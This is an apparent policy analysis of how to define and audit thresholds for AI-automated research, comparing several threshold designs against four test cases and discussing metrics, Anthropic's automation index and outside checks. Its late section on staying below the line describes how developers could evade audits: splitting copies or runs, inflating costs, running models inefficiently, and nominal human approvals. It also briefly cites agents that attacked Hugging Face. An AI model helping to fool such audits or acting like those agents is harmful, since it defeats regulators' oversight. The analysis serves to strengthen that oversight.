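This draft applies to the company, not the model. Suppose each doubling of labor speeds up research by 16%, as Anthropic's figures implied. Doubling the pace would then take 23 times as much labor, or about 22,000 workers on top of the 1,000 engineers. Those workers would cost about $86 million a year using A and $86 billion using B. The company could afford to use A, but it would have to choose to run that many workers. If it ran only ten copies of A, it would stay below the threshold.

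**A two-part statement**

The capability threshold could require one instance to complete at least half of the 100 projects for no more than $1 million each, and the developer would publish the success rate at $100, $10,000 and $1 million. To measure deployment capacity separately, the developer could report every three months how many human-equivalent workers the model could supply to the developer on 5% of its current compute, to a gang with one server, and to a government with $1 billion a month.

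Both models meet the capability part of the threshold. If AI costs fall tenfold a year, a project that costs $1 million, the limit, will cost about $10,000 two years later, the same as 40 hours of an engineer's work. The limit therefore gives two years' warning before AI matches the engineer's cost.

The capacity part separates the models:

| Owner | Workers from A | Workers from B |
|---|---|---|
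| The developer, on 5% of its compute | 130,000 | 130 |
| A gang with one server at $16 an hour | 36 | Fewer than one |
| A government with $1 billion a month | 3.1 million | 3,100 |

Each part of the threshold needs its own duty, or the published capacity figures will be ignored. Meeting the capability part could require the developer to guard the weights. Once the developer's own capacity exceeded that of its 1,000 engineers, it could also have to get an outside review before wide internal use. A would trigger both duties, and B only the first.

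The main drawback is the cost of testing. Testing a model that failed all 100 projects at the highest budget would cost $100 million. Using only ten projects at that budget would cost at most $10 million, but the result would be much less precise.

### Four test cases

**Running costs fall tenfold with no new model.** B now costs $200 an hour, so a 40-hour project costs $8,000. That fits within the fixed-budget test's $20,000 only if the saving comes from better software, because the draft fixes chip rents at their October 2026 level. Someone also has to repeat the test, even though the model hasn't changed. The human-cost clause works as intended, since $200 an hour is less than the human cost of $260.

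The result of the indifference test also depends on where the saving comes from. If it comes from better software, 5% of the company's present compute can run 1,300 workers, enough to replace the engineers. Cheaper chips don't change the result, because the draft counts only the chips the company has now. Measuring the effect on research would miss the change in either case, because adding 1,300 workers to 1,000 engineers would make research only about 20% faster. Under the two-part statement, B's weights would already be guarded, and the next quarterly report would show the developer's capacity passing 1,000.

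**The weights reach a group with little compute.** If a gang with one rented server steals A, it gets the work of 36 people but has no chips to spare for experiments, so it won't overtake a leading laboratory. It can still use that labor for other things or sell the weights to a government. The threshold helps in this case only if it made the developer guard the weights before the theft.

The fixed-budget test, the human-cost clause and the indifference test would all have protected A. The measured effect would not have protected it if the developer had used A mostly to serve customers and the developer's own research hadn't sped up. The two-part statement would have protected A and also shown how little the gang could do with it.

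If the gang had stolen B instead, only the two-part statement would have required B to be protected. B would need protection because a government that bought the file could run 3,100 researchers with it, even though the gang's server would need more than five days to do one hour of B's work.

**One very expensive success is enough for harm.** The developer lets B spend $600,000 on a single problem, and B finds a way to train models for a tenth of the usual cost. Anyone who gets the method can train a far more dangerous model than they could before. B still falls below the threshold on the fixed-budget test, the human-cost clause and the indifference test, because all three depend on its ordinary running costs. Comparing B with people is also misleading, because the same 300 hours from an engineer would cost $78,000, but the engineer might never have found the method.

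The discovery would show up in the measured effect once the developer had trained a model with it, probably months later. The two-part statement would have given an earlier warning, since B can finish the standard projects for $80,000 each. It would still miss a model that needed $5 million for each project.

**Many weak copies working together can finish projects that one copy rarely can.** In this example, another model, C, costs 10 cents per hour for each copy. A single copy loses track of long projects and finishes only 5% of them. When 500 copies divide the work and check each other's results, they finish most of the projects, each in a week and for $8,400. Nobody has shown such a large gap between one copy and many, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached several milestones that a lone agent probably couldn't have.

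The fixed-budget test misses C because it allows only one instance, although the whole group would fit within the $20,000 budget. The human-cost clause covers C, since the group costs $8,400 per project and an engineer costs $10,400, but only if the evaluator thinks to test a group. C also passes the indifference test, because $500 million would pay for about 59,500 of its projects a year, while the company's engineers complete about 48,000. A threshold based on measured effect misses C, because even this much extra labor would speed up research by only about a fifth.

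The two-part statement also fails here, because one copy of C doesn't meet the capability part and the capacity figure would therefore be zero. Replacing "one instance" with "any number of instances within the budget" would fix both this statement and the fixed-budget test. Testers would then have to try several ways of organizing a group, which is harder than running one copy and makes a false negative more likely.

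| Form | Costs fall tenfold (B) | Gang steals the weights (A) | One expensive success (B) | Many weak copies (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget test | Alarm if software caused the fall and someone retests | Alarm | Miss | Miss |
| Human-cost clause | Alarm if someone rechecks the cost | Alarm | Miss | Alarm if testers try groups |
| Indifference test | Alarm if software caused the fall | Alarm | Miss | Alarm |
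| Measured effect | Miss | Miss if the developer made little use of A | Late alarm | Miss |
| Two-part statement | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm up to $1 million a project | Miss, unless testers try groups |

With the wording changed to allow groups, the two-part statement handles all four cases, although it depends on large and expensive tests. The measured effect does badly partly because doubling the pace of research is a demanding requirement. But it doesn't rely on test projects resembling real research, an advantage the table leaves out. If a company sped up its research by using AI in a way no tester had thought of, the speedup would still show up in the measurement. This makes the measured effect a good backup for another threshold, though a poor replacement.

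### Metrics for automated research

A threshold is only useful if somebody can measure the quantities in it. The most detailed proposal comes from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe 14 metrics for how much of AI research AI does and how well people oversee it. The simplest is the capital share of research spending:

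capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

If AI takes over the work of a company's researchers, the company will probably spend a larger share of its money on computing and a smaller share on people. Chan and colleagues rate computing's share of spending as a highly feasible metric because the data already exist in company accounts. They warn that this share can also rise because of bigger training runs, more expensive chips or waste.

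A simple calculation suggests that these problems are serious. Suppose our company spends $500 million a year on researchers and $4.5 billion on computing for research, a capital share of 90%. If it then spends another $500 million on running AI researchers, the share rises to 91%, whether it gets 130,000 workers from A or 130 from B. If it had instead bought no AI labor and chip rents had risen by 20%, the share would have been slightly higher, at 91.5%.

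A breakdown of how the company uses its compute would be more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest separating training, experiments, the company's own use of its models and service to customers. In the example, the AI researchers would show up as 5% of the company's compute. Internal use growing faster than customers' use would suggest automation rather than ordinary growth. To turn the 5% into a number of workers, we would still need to know how much compute the model takes to finish a task. Another of the metrics helps by tracking how much less compute a given level of performance takes each year, ideally for running models as well as training them.

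None of the 14 metrics directly counts the copies running at once, but several could support the other forms of threshold. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks would be a small version of the indifference test. They are expensive because they need skilled researchers as subjects. Counting a company's researchers is cheaper but could mislead, since people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. Headcount could then rise until shortly before full automation.

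That possibility is part of a larger problem with timing. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limited the pace. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so they are better suited to measuring an effect than to giving early warning.

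### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research its own models do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed over sixty research tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the task with no human involvement.

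Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The index measures how much work AI does, but not what that work costs. If AI led 26% of the work of our company's 1,000 engineers, it would be doing roughly what 260 people do. That would cost about $1 million a year with A and $1 billion with B, but the index would be the same. With A, the company could also multiply its AI workforce many times by the next day, which it could not do with B. The index would therefore work better alongside a deployment-capacity figure than as a threshold of its own.

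Its ratings also involve judgment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as close direction, and two companies with identical practices could draw it differently.

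### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some parts of a threshold much more easily than others. Once a company releases a model, anyone with enough money can repeat a test at a fixed budget. They can also estimate running costs from list prices and chip rents, though with a wide margin of error. Chan and colleagues think outside groups could begin to estimate how companies divide their compute and how many researchers they employ.

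The effect of AI on a company's research is much harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this effect and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. One reason is that some models are unreleased. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic covered three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump.

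Anyone with access should be able to check the number of running copies easily. Every action by agents on Anthropic's main research platform passes through a monitor before it takes effect, so the company should have records from which an auditor could count active agents each hour. The auditor would need a rule for whether to count agents that are waiting for a person, and would have to look for agents on other platforms. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026, so the company evidently tracks working time too.

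Some outsiders already have such access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and some private information about how the companies used them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its own employees'. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that the evaluators' job would include monitoring key metrics.

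But evaluators' access doesn't let the public check their conclusions. When METR investigated the pace of research, it was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, but not to publish the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. His reason applies much less to running costs and the number of copies, which show how much a company can do but not how it trains its models. Competitors would still learn something about the company's resources, which is why Chan and colleagues rate data on compute use as highly sensitive.

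They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. A total would show how much compute goes to automated research but not which company had crossed a threshold, so a regulator would need each company's figures to enforce it.

### Staying just below the line

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. How a company could do this depends on the form of the threshold.

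If a threshold counts the copies running at once, a developer can evade it by splitting them between subsidiaries. A company with a limit of 10,000 could run 9,000 in one subsidiary and 9,000 in another. It could also stay under a per-run spending limit by dividing an expensive project into ten cheaper runs, each starting from the previous run's notes. A regulator can close these gaps by treating related companies as one and adding up all runs that share notes or results. Deployment capacity, the number of copies a developer could run, is harder to manipulate this way because it doesn't depend on how the developer divides them.

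A human-cost clause gives the developer a reason to make its AI look expensive. If a model costs $200 an hour to run, the developer could charge its own research department $300 and say that an engineer costs only $260. It could also add a share of the training cost to the hourly price. The drafts above use chip rents instead of the internal price, but the auditor would still have to check how many chips the model needs. The developer could run the model inefficiently during the audit, so the auditor should also ask how many tokens the same chips produce for customers.

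Anthropic's index has a different weakness, which is that a company could move work from level 4 to level 3 by having a person approve more steps, even if that person approved everything without reading it. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list which actions AI may take without approval, but note that formal rules may not match what people do.

A developer can also influence a measured effect through its choice of evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

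A company that measures honestly can still land just under a threshold. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

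METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold needs a rule for uncertain results. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability levels, to warn that a model may reach a main level before the next full assessment. Similarly, a developer could act when the measured speed-up reaches 1.5. Alternatively, the threshold could apply unless the developer showed, with 95% confidence, that the speed-up was below two. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would have triggered either rule.
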